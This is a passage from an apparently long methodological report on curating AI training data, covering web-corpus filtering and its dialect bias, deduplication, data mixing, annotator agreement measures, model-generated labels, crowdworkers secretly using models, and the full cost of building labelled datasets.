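| Too many symbols, too few letters | 56.5 billion | 22.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 billion | 12.5% |
| Nothing left after line clean-up | 7.1 billion | 2.8% |
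| Not English | 6.2 billion | 2.4% |
| Too few sentences, or too many odd ones | 9.3 billion | 3.7% |

The length rule removed the most, and it affects people who write briefly. The last rule deletes any page that has fewer than five sentences, or in which at least 20% of the sentences look questionable, for example because they contain many capitalized words. It can therefore remove a short notice or a list of book titles. Each filter's count also depends on the order in which the filters run. The English filter's total looks small partly because it ran only on the pages left by five earlier filters.

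The published counts don't quite add up. Removing 216.9 billion documents from 252.6 billion leaves 35.7 billion, but the report lists 38.7 billion. The percentages fit a starting pool of about 256 billion documents. An outsider can spot the discrepancy only because the team published the counts.

Lists of banned websites have their own errors. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a large English corpus, reports that common lists include popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list that blocked a whole site if too many of its pages contained banned expressions or named a dating site. The researchers adjusted both limits by hand and wrote in a footnote that the list includes many harmless sites.

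Filtering rules that suit news articles can delete mathematics because it is full of symbols and digits. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes separate curation methods to keep scientific, mathematical and programming text in a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens.

### Removing duplicates and test questions, and scoring quality

Exact copies made up 67% of the documents remaining in the Olmo team's pool, and deleting them left 12.8 billion. The team next kept only the most recently crawled web page from each group of near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. It then cut passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly, which removed another 14% of the text. Removing near-duplicates requires deciding how similar two documents may be before one is removed, and the team set that threshold at 75% for its separate collection of academic PDFs.

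Removing duplicates with too low a similarity threshold deletes documents that share standard wording but differ in substance, such as court forms or notices from neighbouring councils. Researchers disagree about whether to remove duplicates across a whole corpus, because doing so may delete a lot of good text. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) acknowledges this objection, but its team did it anyway, arguing that the loss mattered less because they had so much data. The Olmo team notes that widely copied documents tend to be slightly better, and that removing duplicates discards this signal of quality.

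A quality classifier then scores each page by how closely it resembles examples that someone chose as good. The Olmo team's good examples were chatbot conversations, instructions with model-written answers, and explanations from a Reddit forum. Its bad examples were a sample of general web text. "Quality" therefore means something like "reads like a helpful explanation", and a strict cutoff removes pages by people who write in other ways. In *From Data to Device*, a minimum score of 1 kept 48% of the words, a minimum of 2 kept 17%, and a minimum of 3 kept 4%.

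Developers also try to remove test questions that a model could memorize, and they must choose how much text has to match. Dodge and colleagues looked for exact matches in C4, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and found 2% to 25% of the reference answers for several writing tasks. For one reading test, 54% of the input sentences were in C4. Those sentences came from Wikipedia, so deleting every page with a match would remove ordinary encyclopedia articles. A stricter definition of a match would keep those articles but miss reworded questions.

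### Choosing the mix

The last step sets mixing weights, which are the shares of training text that come from each source or topic. A low weight doesn't delete a group of writers, but the model sees little of their text. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, which gave 480 buckets, and used comparison runs to choose the weights for topics and sources. In a comparison run, a developer trains small models on different versions of the data and compares their results. The team's method had three steps:

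1. Train many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different random mix. The team used about five models for every topic or source.
2. Fit a formula for each test that predicts the score from the weights.
3. Search for the mix with the best predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

The team tested the web mix on models with 1 billion parameters, using bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts the correct answer (lower is better). Compared with the natural proportions, the new mix lowered the score by 0.056 on average and by up to 0.209. It worsened the score on 13 of 54 tasks, by at most 0.035. The mix gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software.

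Some choices did not come from these runs. The team fixed web text at 75% and code at 25% while it compared programming languages. It also used an older corpus to choose the first topic weights, because its own was unfinished, and expected the result to carry over. Within each topic, it repeated better pages more often. In one example from the report, the worst 40% of pages are removed and the best 5% appear seven times.

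### What C4's word list removed

C4 shows what can happen when nobody examines the deleted text. Its makers removed every page that contained any entry from a public list of "bad" words, originally written to clean up a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without that filter and compared the two versions.

The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents. That was about 8% of the documents, but they contained 21% of the tokens. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics. Among pages that mentioned the identity groups the researchers checked, those that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. Some of the removed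 pages were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

The researchers also used a model to guess each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. The researchers advised against such lists, and recommended that anyone who filters a web corpus should document what they exclude.

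The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because the model was trained on tweets. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect, read C4 texts that the model had assigned to it. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the model scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the texts without them were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for texts the model labels as the dialect, and the rate for dialect speakers' own writing could be higher or lower.

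Newer filters seem to have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 favoured mainstream White English over African American Language. They compared average scores, which don't show how many documents each filter would remove at a given cutoff. Across 12 corpora, the dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Sources may matter even more than filters, since transcripts of everyday speech are rare online.

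### How small losses compound

Filters that each look acceptable can do damage in combination. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 100,000 of them in one dialect, and five filters run in turn. Each filter keeps 80% of the dialect documents it receives and 90% of the others.

| After filter | Dialect documents | Other documents | Dialect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10.0% |
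| 1 | 80,000 | 810,000 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 64,000 | 729,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 51,200 | 656,100 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 40,960 | 590,490 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 531,441 | 5.8% |

No filter lowers the dialect's share by more than about one percentage point, so an engineer who reviews the filters one at a time might approve them all. Together, they keep only 33% of the dialect documents, compared with 59% of the others. Each filter multiplies the ratio of dialect to other documents by 8/9, so ten such filters would reduce the dialect's share to 3.3%.

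The example assumes that every filter removes the same share of the documents that reach it. In a real pipeline, several filters may reject the same pages, and most pages that pass the first two may also pass the rest. The total loss would then be smaller than the total calculated from the separate rates. Measuring the actual loss requires counting each group at the start and after every step.

### How dataset makers decided

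For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset makers, including makers of C4 and of the image dataset LAION-5B, between July and September 2022. Asked how they had made choices like these, many of them described improvising under pressure of time and money.

One of C4's makers said the team took the word list "as is" because changing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the filter. The same person called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" as a way to remove pornography. The team accepted it because benchmarks rarely mention sex, so the filter "probably doesn't hurt the model". Nine people worked on the project, and none was responsible for the dataset.

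The team behind a video dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture wanted equal numbers of men and women, but men were overrepresented and the team could not spare any recordings to correct this. TweetEval, a benchmark built from existing datasets, did not check them for bias because most had already been published. One researcher said authors may leave such things out of a paper because reviewers copy the limitations they admit and use them to reject it.

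Most of the 18 interviewees worked at universities or non-profit organisations, and company employees were generally reluctant to take part. The interviews therefore can't show how common these habits are at the companies that build the largest models. They do show that readers could not have learned from the C4 paper why the team used that list.

### What comparison runs can justify

Many developers would answer that their reasons don't matter much if they test the results, and comparison runs do have advantages over intuition. The Olmo team tried a published set of rules for spotting bad sentences, found that only two improved the data, and dropped the rest. It also found that repeating the best pages worked better than keeping one copy of every page above a cutoff.

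The results can be unreliable, however. When Li and colleagues trained one 1-billion-parameter model on text from each extractor, trafilatura beat resiliparse by 29.6 to 28.5. After three runs each, the averages were 28.6 and 28.3, a difference well within the variation between runs. The Olmo team removed some yes-or-no tests from its evaluation set because models tended to swing between the more common answer and the less common one.

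Training settings can also change which dataset gives better results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a well-known corpus with a version with more duplicates removed. The original did better at one learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate. Developers tune a large model's settings to its data, so they may choose the wrong dataset if they rely on a small test at one fixed rate.

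To address this, the researchers train the small models at a very low learning rate. They ranked 23 versions of training data using a 125-million-parameter model and compared the ranking with one from tuned 1-billion-parameter models. The rank correlation rose above 0.95, where 1 means identical order. This makes small runs much more useful, although leading models are hundreds of times larger than the largest in the study.

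Even if small and large models agree more closely on which data is best, both are still scored on the same tests. Wang and colleagues ranked the data by how well models predicted held-out text from the Pile, an older corpus. Deas and colleagues labelled 0.08% of its documents as African American Language, so a filter that deleted the whole dialect would barely affect that score. Deas and colleagues also argue that standard benchmarks give developers little reason to keep the dialect. When the Olmo team switched to tests that emphasized question answering, mathematics or code, its method produced a different data mix each time.

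The objection is strongest against runs with a narrow set of tests. The three extractors scored almost the same on Li and colleagues' general benchmarks, but very differently on a test on tables. A developer who cares about a dialect could add a test for it. But a comparison run can only show the effect on a model's scores. Whether to exclude pages about same-sex marriage depends partly on whom the model should serve, and someone has to decide that and be able to explain it.

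### Why the same method gives different data

Two teams could both write that they "extracted the text, kept English pages, removed duplicates and filtered for quality" and still end up with mostly different pages just because they used different text extractors. They might also set different cutoffs, train their quality classifiers on different examples, or keep different copies of a duplicated page. The researchers who rebuilt ImageNet had a similar problem with the rule for combining annotators' answers.

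Publishing the code helps but may not be enough. Google's lawyers let C4's makers release instructions for building the corpus but not the corpus itself, and Dodge and colleagues put the cost of running the scripts at thousands of dollars. A paper's own descriptions can also conflict. The main text of *Olmo 3* describes extracting text from raw web archives, while its appendix refers to files that Common Crawl had already converted to plain text.

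A decision log is a dated list of these choices, which a team writes as it makes them. To let another team repeat the work, it needs at least these entries:

| Entry | Example from a published pipeline |
|---|---|
| The step, its position, and the program with its version | *Olmo 3* gives the version numbers of its PDF reader |
| The threshold and the alternatives | *From Data to Device* gives the words kept at three quality cutoffs |
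| The amount removed, in documents and tokens | *FLUX* lists it for each small rule |
| The amount removed from each group of writers | Dodge and colleagues compare four dialect labels |
| The reason, and who decided | RefinedWeb's makers explain why they left out Wikipedia |
| Comparison runs, with settings, repeats and losses | *Olmo 3* reports the 13 tasks that got worse |
| A sample of the deleted text | Dodge and colleagues host C4 without the word-list filter |

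*FLUX* (2026), which describes another web corpus, reports how many documents individual rules removed. This detail is useful because some rules hardly matter. On one set of crawl files, a rule about lines ending in dots removed 708,916 documents, while a rule about brackets removed 323. But the same table lists 73 million tokens as 1.13% and 553 million as 0.13%, so the percentages must be of different totals. A log should therefore give the total along with each percentage.

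The reason for a choice matters most when someone else reuses the data. RefinedWeb excludes Wikipedia and arXiv, a site for research papers, because its makers expected to combine it with other corpora that included them. A developer who didn't know this and used RefinedWeb alone would train a model on almost no encyclopedia text. Teams that filter agent trajectories by reward also need to log their reasons.

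Teams are more likely to skip the sample of deleted text than any other entry, because it means storing material they have decided not to use. A random sample of just 10,000 of the documents each filter deleted would be enough to estimate how much of a common dialect the filter removed. But that sample might contain only ten or twenty documents in a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, so the team would have to search for more before deleting the rest.

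## Getting labels from people and models

After pretraining, most training and test data needs labels, and each label records a judgment. To check or repeat the labeling, another team has to know what question the annotators answered, who they were, and what happened when they disagreed.

### From written criteria to released guidelines

Labeling starts with written criteria that define each label, give examples and set rules for borderline cases. Criteria that seem clear to their author often fail in use, so the next step is a pilot in which several people label the same small batch. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. In their first pilot, they asked a single question, and agreement was only 0.175 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They then split the question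 in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. In later rounds, agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49 on a closely related measure. Splitting the question also showed that people disagreed more about tone than about topic.

The right annotators depend on the task. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, James (2026) notes that legal text often needs specialists, while non-experts' combined labels can be reliable for general tasks such as judging sentiment. A group of similar experts may agree because they share a bias. Training usually means practice with feedback, and a qualification test shows who has understood the criteria. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight German speakers through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and kept six after a 50-item test. Paying annotators a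 flat fee per item rewards speed.

Several people should label each item independently, but few teams can afford this for a whole dataset. Hakimi and colleagues had three or six people label each of the 1,200 evaluation comments, and one person label each of the 3,800 training comments. An outside expert later relabelled 120 of the evaluation comments without seeing the earlier labels. The expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the original labellers had been unanimous.

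A team should measure agreement between annotators while it can still change the guidelines. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, by Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), two experienced annotators labeled 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews in five batches. After each batch, they discussed their differences and tightened the guidelines, for instance on whether a job title can count as the thing under review. Their agreement, measured as overlap on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the last. They then revised the labels on 48 sentences in a second pass.

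Teams can settle disputes by majority vote, by discussion, or by asking another annotator or an expert. Sometimes the criteria are at fault. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) describes XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hateful posts from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Two annotators disagreed about whether Kenya's Kikuyu and Kalenjin are ethnic minorities. One thought so because most other groups are pitted against them, while the other pointed to their numbers and political power. The team added a new label, "large ethnic group", and sent back every passage the change might affect, including those the annotators had agreed on. The supervisor in the broadband example skipped this step after changing the rule on price complaints.

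Finally, the team releases the guidelines, including the examples and rulings it added during labeling. Without them, a later team extending the dataset has to guess the rules from the labels.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators who label the same items, corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

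κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

Suppose two annotators review the same 100 chatbot answers, and each calls 90 of them acceptable. They agree on 84:

| | Second annotator: acceptable | Second annotator: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
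| First annotator: acceptable | 82 | 8 |
| First annotator: unacceptable | 8 | 2 |

By chance, both would say "acceptable" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and "unacceptable" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each annotator had instead accepted 50 answers, the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68.

The low value reflects real disagreement about which answers to reject. Of the 18 answers that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only two, so a developer who wants to catch unacceptable answers can't rely on these labels.

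Still, critics call it a paradox that kappa can be so low when raw agreement is high, and James describes alternatives. Bennett's S, which assumes that all labels are equally likely, gives 0.68 for the table above. Gwet's AC1, designed for lopsided labels, gives 0.80. A paper therefore has to name its measure. It should also give a confidence interval, which for this kappa is wide, from about −0.14 to 0.36, because there are only 100 items. Other common measures include Fleiss' kappa, which handles three or more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for missing labels.

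High agreement shows that annotators applied the criteria consistently, but they may have been consistently wrong. In the restaurant study, two students misread the guidelines and marked every unmentioned topic in a sentence as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. On that task, agreement was about 51 in two of the students' five batches and above 80 in the others, which helped expose the mistake. If all the students had made the same mistake, agreement would have been high.

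### Is disagreement noise or information?

Dataset makers have traditionally treated disagreement among annotators as noise and removed it. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that this approach assumes every item has one true label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of labels for sexism in Arabic dialects, traces how researchers came to question that assumption. Some argued that people often disagree because an item is ambiguous. Others studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. If the disagreement had come only from random mistakes, one answer should have become clearly dominant. "Perspectivist" researchers now want datasets to keep annotators' differing opinions.

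The older view that disagreement is error is still partly right. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) notes that annotators also differ because some misinterpret the text. A dataset that keeps every label therefore includes those errors.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by poor task design or careless work from disagreement caused by ambiguous text or by differences in annotators' perspectives. The students' "neutral" labels came from misread guidelines and would make bad training data. One comment in the TikTok study is ambiguous because it combines a familiar line about taking people as they are with a sarcastic emoji and *Leitkultur*, a loaded German word that implies cultural assimilation. The writer could be mocking either tolerance or assimilation, and better guidelines wouldn't settle which. Perspective also affects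 labels, and research that James cites found large differences between countries in how people label English hate speech.

Repeated labels help tell these cases apart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models a label as the annotator's view of the right answer plus error in expressing it. Someone who changes their answer when they see an item again is being inconsistent, while two people who each stick to different answers probably understand the item differently. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) also recommends having annotators mark the words that led them to a label, after a study in which the researchers couldn't tell what their annotators had focused on.

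A moderation system has to remove a post or leave it up, so its developer needs a rule for combining annotators' votes. The developer can apply that rule later if the dataset contains each annotator's label, which takes very little storage. Nobody can recover the votes from the majority label alone. Keeping them doesn't always change the result. Because Hakimi and colleagues had the separate votes, they could rescore their classifiers using all of them, and the comparison between human and GPT-5.2 labels came out the same way for each type of classifier.

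### What papers report about annotators

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, measured how well papers on natural language processing (NLP) describe annotation by people. They searched titles and abstracts from the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation". Of the 1,995 papers they found, 1,603 described annotation by people in enough detail to analyse. One paper may use different annotators for different tasks, so they counted tasks rather than papers, and found 2,667.

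A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To test it, 12 people labelled 41 other papers containing 72 tasks, with at least two people per paper, then resolved their disagreements. The model matched the resolved labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other before resolving disagreements (79.2%).

| Detail | Tasks that report it |
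|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The figure for expertise is generous because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. The paper counts only 1,245 tasks, or 47%, with an identifiable level of expertise. About 60% of tasks report no measure of agreement, although some of these had only one annotator. Only 14 tasks kept disagreements as a spread of labels, so perspectivist arguments seem to have had little effect on practice. The figure for guidelines is among the less certain, because even the human readers often disagreed about whether a paper had released enough to repeat the work.

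In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of these venues, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. To look for an effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details it reported. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, took a small step up in 2022, and then rose more slowly. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain from the checklist.

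Overall reporting was already improving before the checklist, which may have formalized habits that were spreading anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore overstate the checklist's effect. The share of tasks with released guidelines rose from 20.1% in 2018–2021 to 39.8% in 2022–2025, and the share that reported training annotators rose from 12.9% to 21.0%. The slowdown might also have come from a change in the kinds of papers published. After 2022, many more used annotators to evaluate models' outputs, and such papers report less than those that build datasets. But scores levelled off for both kinds at about the same time. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the checklist.

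### One language inside a larger collection

A dataset can report good overall agreement and still have unreliable labels in one language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines data that developers use to train and test models on harmful content in Hausa, Swahili and French. Of the 25 combinations of language and resource it covers, only six had their own published agreement figure.

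The lowest agreement between annotators was a kappa of 0.13, for the Kenyan slice of XTREMESPEECH. The dataset is otherwise well documented, with a definition for every label and a full data statement, and its annotators were local fact-checkers. Across all four countries, kappa was 0.23 for whether a post was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, and 0.69 for which group it targeted.

Onuoha and colleagues blame the severity categories, not the annotators, because they think the categories probably don't match distinctions the annotators share. The much better agreement on targets makes this plausible. But Kenya had only two annotators, so one of them could instead have read the categories unusually. About 65% of the Kenyan passages are labelled derogatory, and such an imbalance tends to lower kappa. Maronikolakis and colleagues also point out that they collected no neutral posts, which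 are easier to label.

The figure is also weak evidence about Swahili, the language under which the audit lists it, because only 405 of the slice's 5,181 passages are in Swahili alone. The rest are in English or a mixture. Only one person rated each slice, so the audit has no measure of agreement between raters, a weakness similar to that of the datasets it criticizes.

A shortage of data in a language doesn't by itself explain low agreement between annotators. In AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in African languages, kappa was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili, although Hausa generally has fewer resources. Some dataset makers also have a good reason not to measure agreement, because each extra annotator has to read abuse. Onuoha and colleagues accept this reason but note that it matters most for languages with few annotators, whose labels then get the least checking.

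### How models compare with people

Language models can label far more items than a team could pay people to label. Hakimi and colleagues compared model and human labels by training four types of small classifier on each set and testing them against the crowd's majority labels. With the same 3,800 training comments, labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked about as well as human labels for three types and better for the fourth. The researchers then trained the classifiers on GPT-5.2's labels for 24,774 comments, which cost about a tenth as much as the human labels for 3,800. Three of the four types then scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher than with human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

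Human annotators confirmed only 61% of the individual comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged as hostile in the shared sample. The errors also clustered by topic. On border control, GPT-5.2's flagging rate was 49 percentage points above the human rate, and the other model tested, Qwen3.5, did even worse. More labels from the same model would repeat this error rather than cancel it out.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of errors had confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss more mistakes. The wording of the task affected the model's labels, as it had people's. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of all comments when given the single question and 21.8% when given the two separate ones.

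Donhauser and colleagues compared more kinds of annotator. Crowdworkers, students, the open model Gemma 3 and one expert labelled the same 1,000 training sentences. In the harder version of the task, they had to find the phrase under review, its topic and the sentiment. The table shows how well the annotators in each group agreed, and how well a LLaMA model performed after training on their labels:

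| Source of labels | Agreement within the group | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 32 | 65.5 |
| Students | 51 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3, five runs | 90 | 66.2 |
| One expert | Not applicable | 71.5 |

Gemma's runs agreed with each other far more than the students did, but with one training method its labels produced a worse model than theirs. Five runs of one model are closer to one person answering five times than to five independent annotators. With two of the other three methods, Gemma's labels beat the students' by three to four points, although one of those methods used Gemma itself, which may have given its labels an advantage. The expert's labels usually worked best, but the expert was correcting existing labels rather than labelling from scratch.

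Models also do worse on tasks that people find hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models agreed less with trained human coders on the same tasks where the coders agreed less with each other. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the models did on every task. This supports using models instead of crowdworkers for some jobs, but using a model doesn't fix vague criteria. Labels from a single model can also hide the range of opinion that several people would have shown. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* recommends checking a model's labels against a hand-labelled sample for every new task.

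### What to record about a model annotator

A model's name is not enough to identify it. As *OLAF* (2025) warns in a proposal for software engineering research, a company can change a model's behaviour while keeping the same name. Recent guidance asks for details that mostly correspond to those a team should record about people:

| For people | For a model |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, expertise and languages | Exact model and version, and the date and time of each request |
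| Guidelines and later rulings | Full prompt with its examples, and how the team arrived at it |
| Training and qualification tests | Results on a hand-labelled sample, with its size and how the team chose it |
| Working conditions | Settings such as temperature, which controls randomness, and how the team shortened long documents |
| Each person's labels | The output of every run |
| Rules for settling disputes | Rules for combining runs, and for passing an item to a person |

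*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends logging prompts, settings and outputs automatically, because a small change in a prompt may alter many labels. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) acknowledges that nobody will report every prompt they tried, but recommends that researchers describe what they changed and how it affected the output. Otherwise a team could try prompts until one gave the answer they wanted. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends rerunning a fixed set of items whenever the version changes and reporting how often human reviewers overturn the model's labels.

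### Crowdworkers who secretly use models

Labels and texts that a team buys from people may come from a model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses they believed came from a model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed such responses.

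These figures count researchers who noticed the problem, not workers who used a model. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two estimates for workers. One study estimated that 30% to 40% relied on models to produce text, and in another, 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

Researchers mostly have to guess whether workers secretly used AI. The most common signs were a style that seemed typical of AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. Only five used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. Secret use is probably even harder to spot when workers only choose a label from a list, because there is no writing style to examine. If some of the "human" labels came from a model, people and models would seem to agree more than they do. Donhauser and colleagues say they can't rule this out for their students and crowdworkers, even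 though they forbade outside help.

Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions. Most of the 31 warned workers not to use models, and ten disabled copying and pasting, which slows cheating but doesn't prevent it. Refusing to pay for suspect work risks punishing honest people on weak evidence. Twenty-five of the 44 removed the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a flag, and six kept them without any special treatment. Anyone who reuses the data from those six may take the text for human writing.

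## Working out what a dataset really costs

The price of one label is a poor guide to the price of a dataset, because a team that removes suspect answers from crowdworkers has often already paid for them. Someone also has to write the criteria, test applicants, settle disagreements and look after the files, and published costs often leave that work out.

### A budget, line by line

Suppose the broadband company labels its 5,000 customer messages again, more carefully. It pays annotators $20 an hour, the analyst and supervisor $50, an engineer $60 and a lawyer $200. All these figures are invented.

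| Line | What the company pays for | Cost | In published costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 60 hours writing criteria and running two pilots | $3,000 | Usually omitted |
| Recruitment | A paid one-hour test for ten applicants, plus 8 hours of the supervisor's time | $600 | Usually omitted |
| Annotator training | 10 hours for each of four people | $800 | Usually omitted |
| Labels | Two labels per message, at 100 labels an hour | $2,000 | Usually included |
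| Rejected work | Redoing one annotator's 2,500 labels | $500 | Usually omitted |
| Disputes | 20 hours of the supervisor's time on 600 messages | $1,000 | Usually omitted |
| Engineering | 50 hours on the export, the labelling tool and near-duplicates | $3,000 | Usually omitted |
| Legal review | 6 hours on personal data and customers' terms | $1,200 | Usually omitted |
| Upkeep | 40 hours in the first year, mostly to add queues for mobile contracts | $2,000 | Usually omitted |
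| Total | | $14,100 | |

The last column follows the pattern of the three published projects described below, which put a price on labels and seldom on anything else.

Effective cost is the money spent divided by the number of usable items. If the company removes 300 near-duplicates, it has 4,700 usable messages at $3.00 each. Someone who counted only the pay for labels would get 40 cents each.

Design and legal review would cost about the same for 50,000 messages, so they make up a larger share of the total for small datasets. The costs of upkeep and legal trouble are the hardest to predict. A review of RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, took two years, and the Bartz settlement is costing Anthropic $1.5 billion.

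### When a team discards most of its workers

Rejected work can more than double the price of a label. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, a person in general or one specific person. The annotators included 41 crowdworkers who had listed English language among their skills. Each labelled 48 comments in about an hour for £15, which comes to $40.98 per 100 examples. Hartmann paid all 41 but discarded the work of 23, so 100 usable examples cost $40.98 × 41/18, or about $93.33. Seven local students cost $68.75 per 100, and Hartmann concluded that they were cheaper per usable example.

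That conclusion depends on how Hartmann chose whom to discard. Hartmann first excluded anyone who scored below chance on comments that made sense only with the surrounding thread, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. This rule discards at least half of any group, however careful its members are. Since 20 of the 48 people were kept, the first step, which tested attention, can have removed only about eight. If all eight were crowdworkers and Hartmann had discarded nobody else, the effective cost would have been about $51.

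The same filter kept only two of the seven students, but the comparison counts all the students' work as usable. The last row below applies the filter to both groups:

| Cost per 100 examples | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Correct labels | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Usable labels, filtering only the crowdworkers | $93.33 | $68.75 |
| Usable labels, filtering both groups | $93.33 | $240.63 |

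The last figure could easily have been very different, since it comes from only seven students. But which group is cheaper depends on the definition of "usable", so a team should fix that definition before it sees the results. A team could also take a majority vote instead of discarding annotators. The majority vote of all 48 annotators was right on 86.2% of comments, while the 20 whom Hartmann kept averaged 78.5% individually. But a vote requires paying for several labels per comment.

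The best model in the study scored 94.5%. Hartmann gives no price for model labels, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a loss, so the fee is not the true cost. For a sense of scale, Hartmann cites linguists who spent $104 on fees in a project that labelled more than 140,000 lines of text, or about 7 cents per 100 lines. Their task was different, and the fees exclude the time people spent designing prompts and checking results. When labels are this cheap, those other costs make up nearly the whole budget.

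### When training costs more than labelling

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted captions of about 400 words for clips lasting a few seconds. A model drafted each caption, a trained person explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it. The annotators had to distinguish a camera moving forward from one zooming, and a person's left from the left of the frame.

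More than 600 people applied, about 20 wrote captions, and about eight of those became reviewers. Training was the largest cost, because a new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid practice to reach 90% accuracy on the project's exams. Cen and colleagues say this is the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

The project published its pay rates but not its total cost. An annotator earns $30 for ten videos, plus $5 for high accuracy or minus up to $15 for errors. A reviewer earns $15 for checking an accurate set and up to $35 for correcting a very poor one. The reviewer's pay rises by as much as the annotator's falls, so the project pays $50 for every ten videos regardless of errors. At that rate, 4,000 videos cost $20,000.

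Training probably cost more than captioning. A video takes about 15 minutes to caption, so the base pay is about $12 an hour. If trainees earned the same rate for 20 hours a week, training would cost about $1,560 to $3,120 per person, or $31,000 to $62,000 for 20 people. That adds $8 to $16 per video to the $5 for captioning. If the same 20 people captioned 40,000 videos, training would add only $0.80 to $1.60 per video.

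The reviewers' share of the $50 seems to have been well spent. Measured by overlap with reference captions, a model's captions scored 18.2 when it was trained on critiques that passed the second check and 14.8 when it was trained on unchecked critiques.

### A total that leaves out the tool

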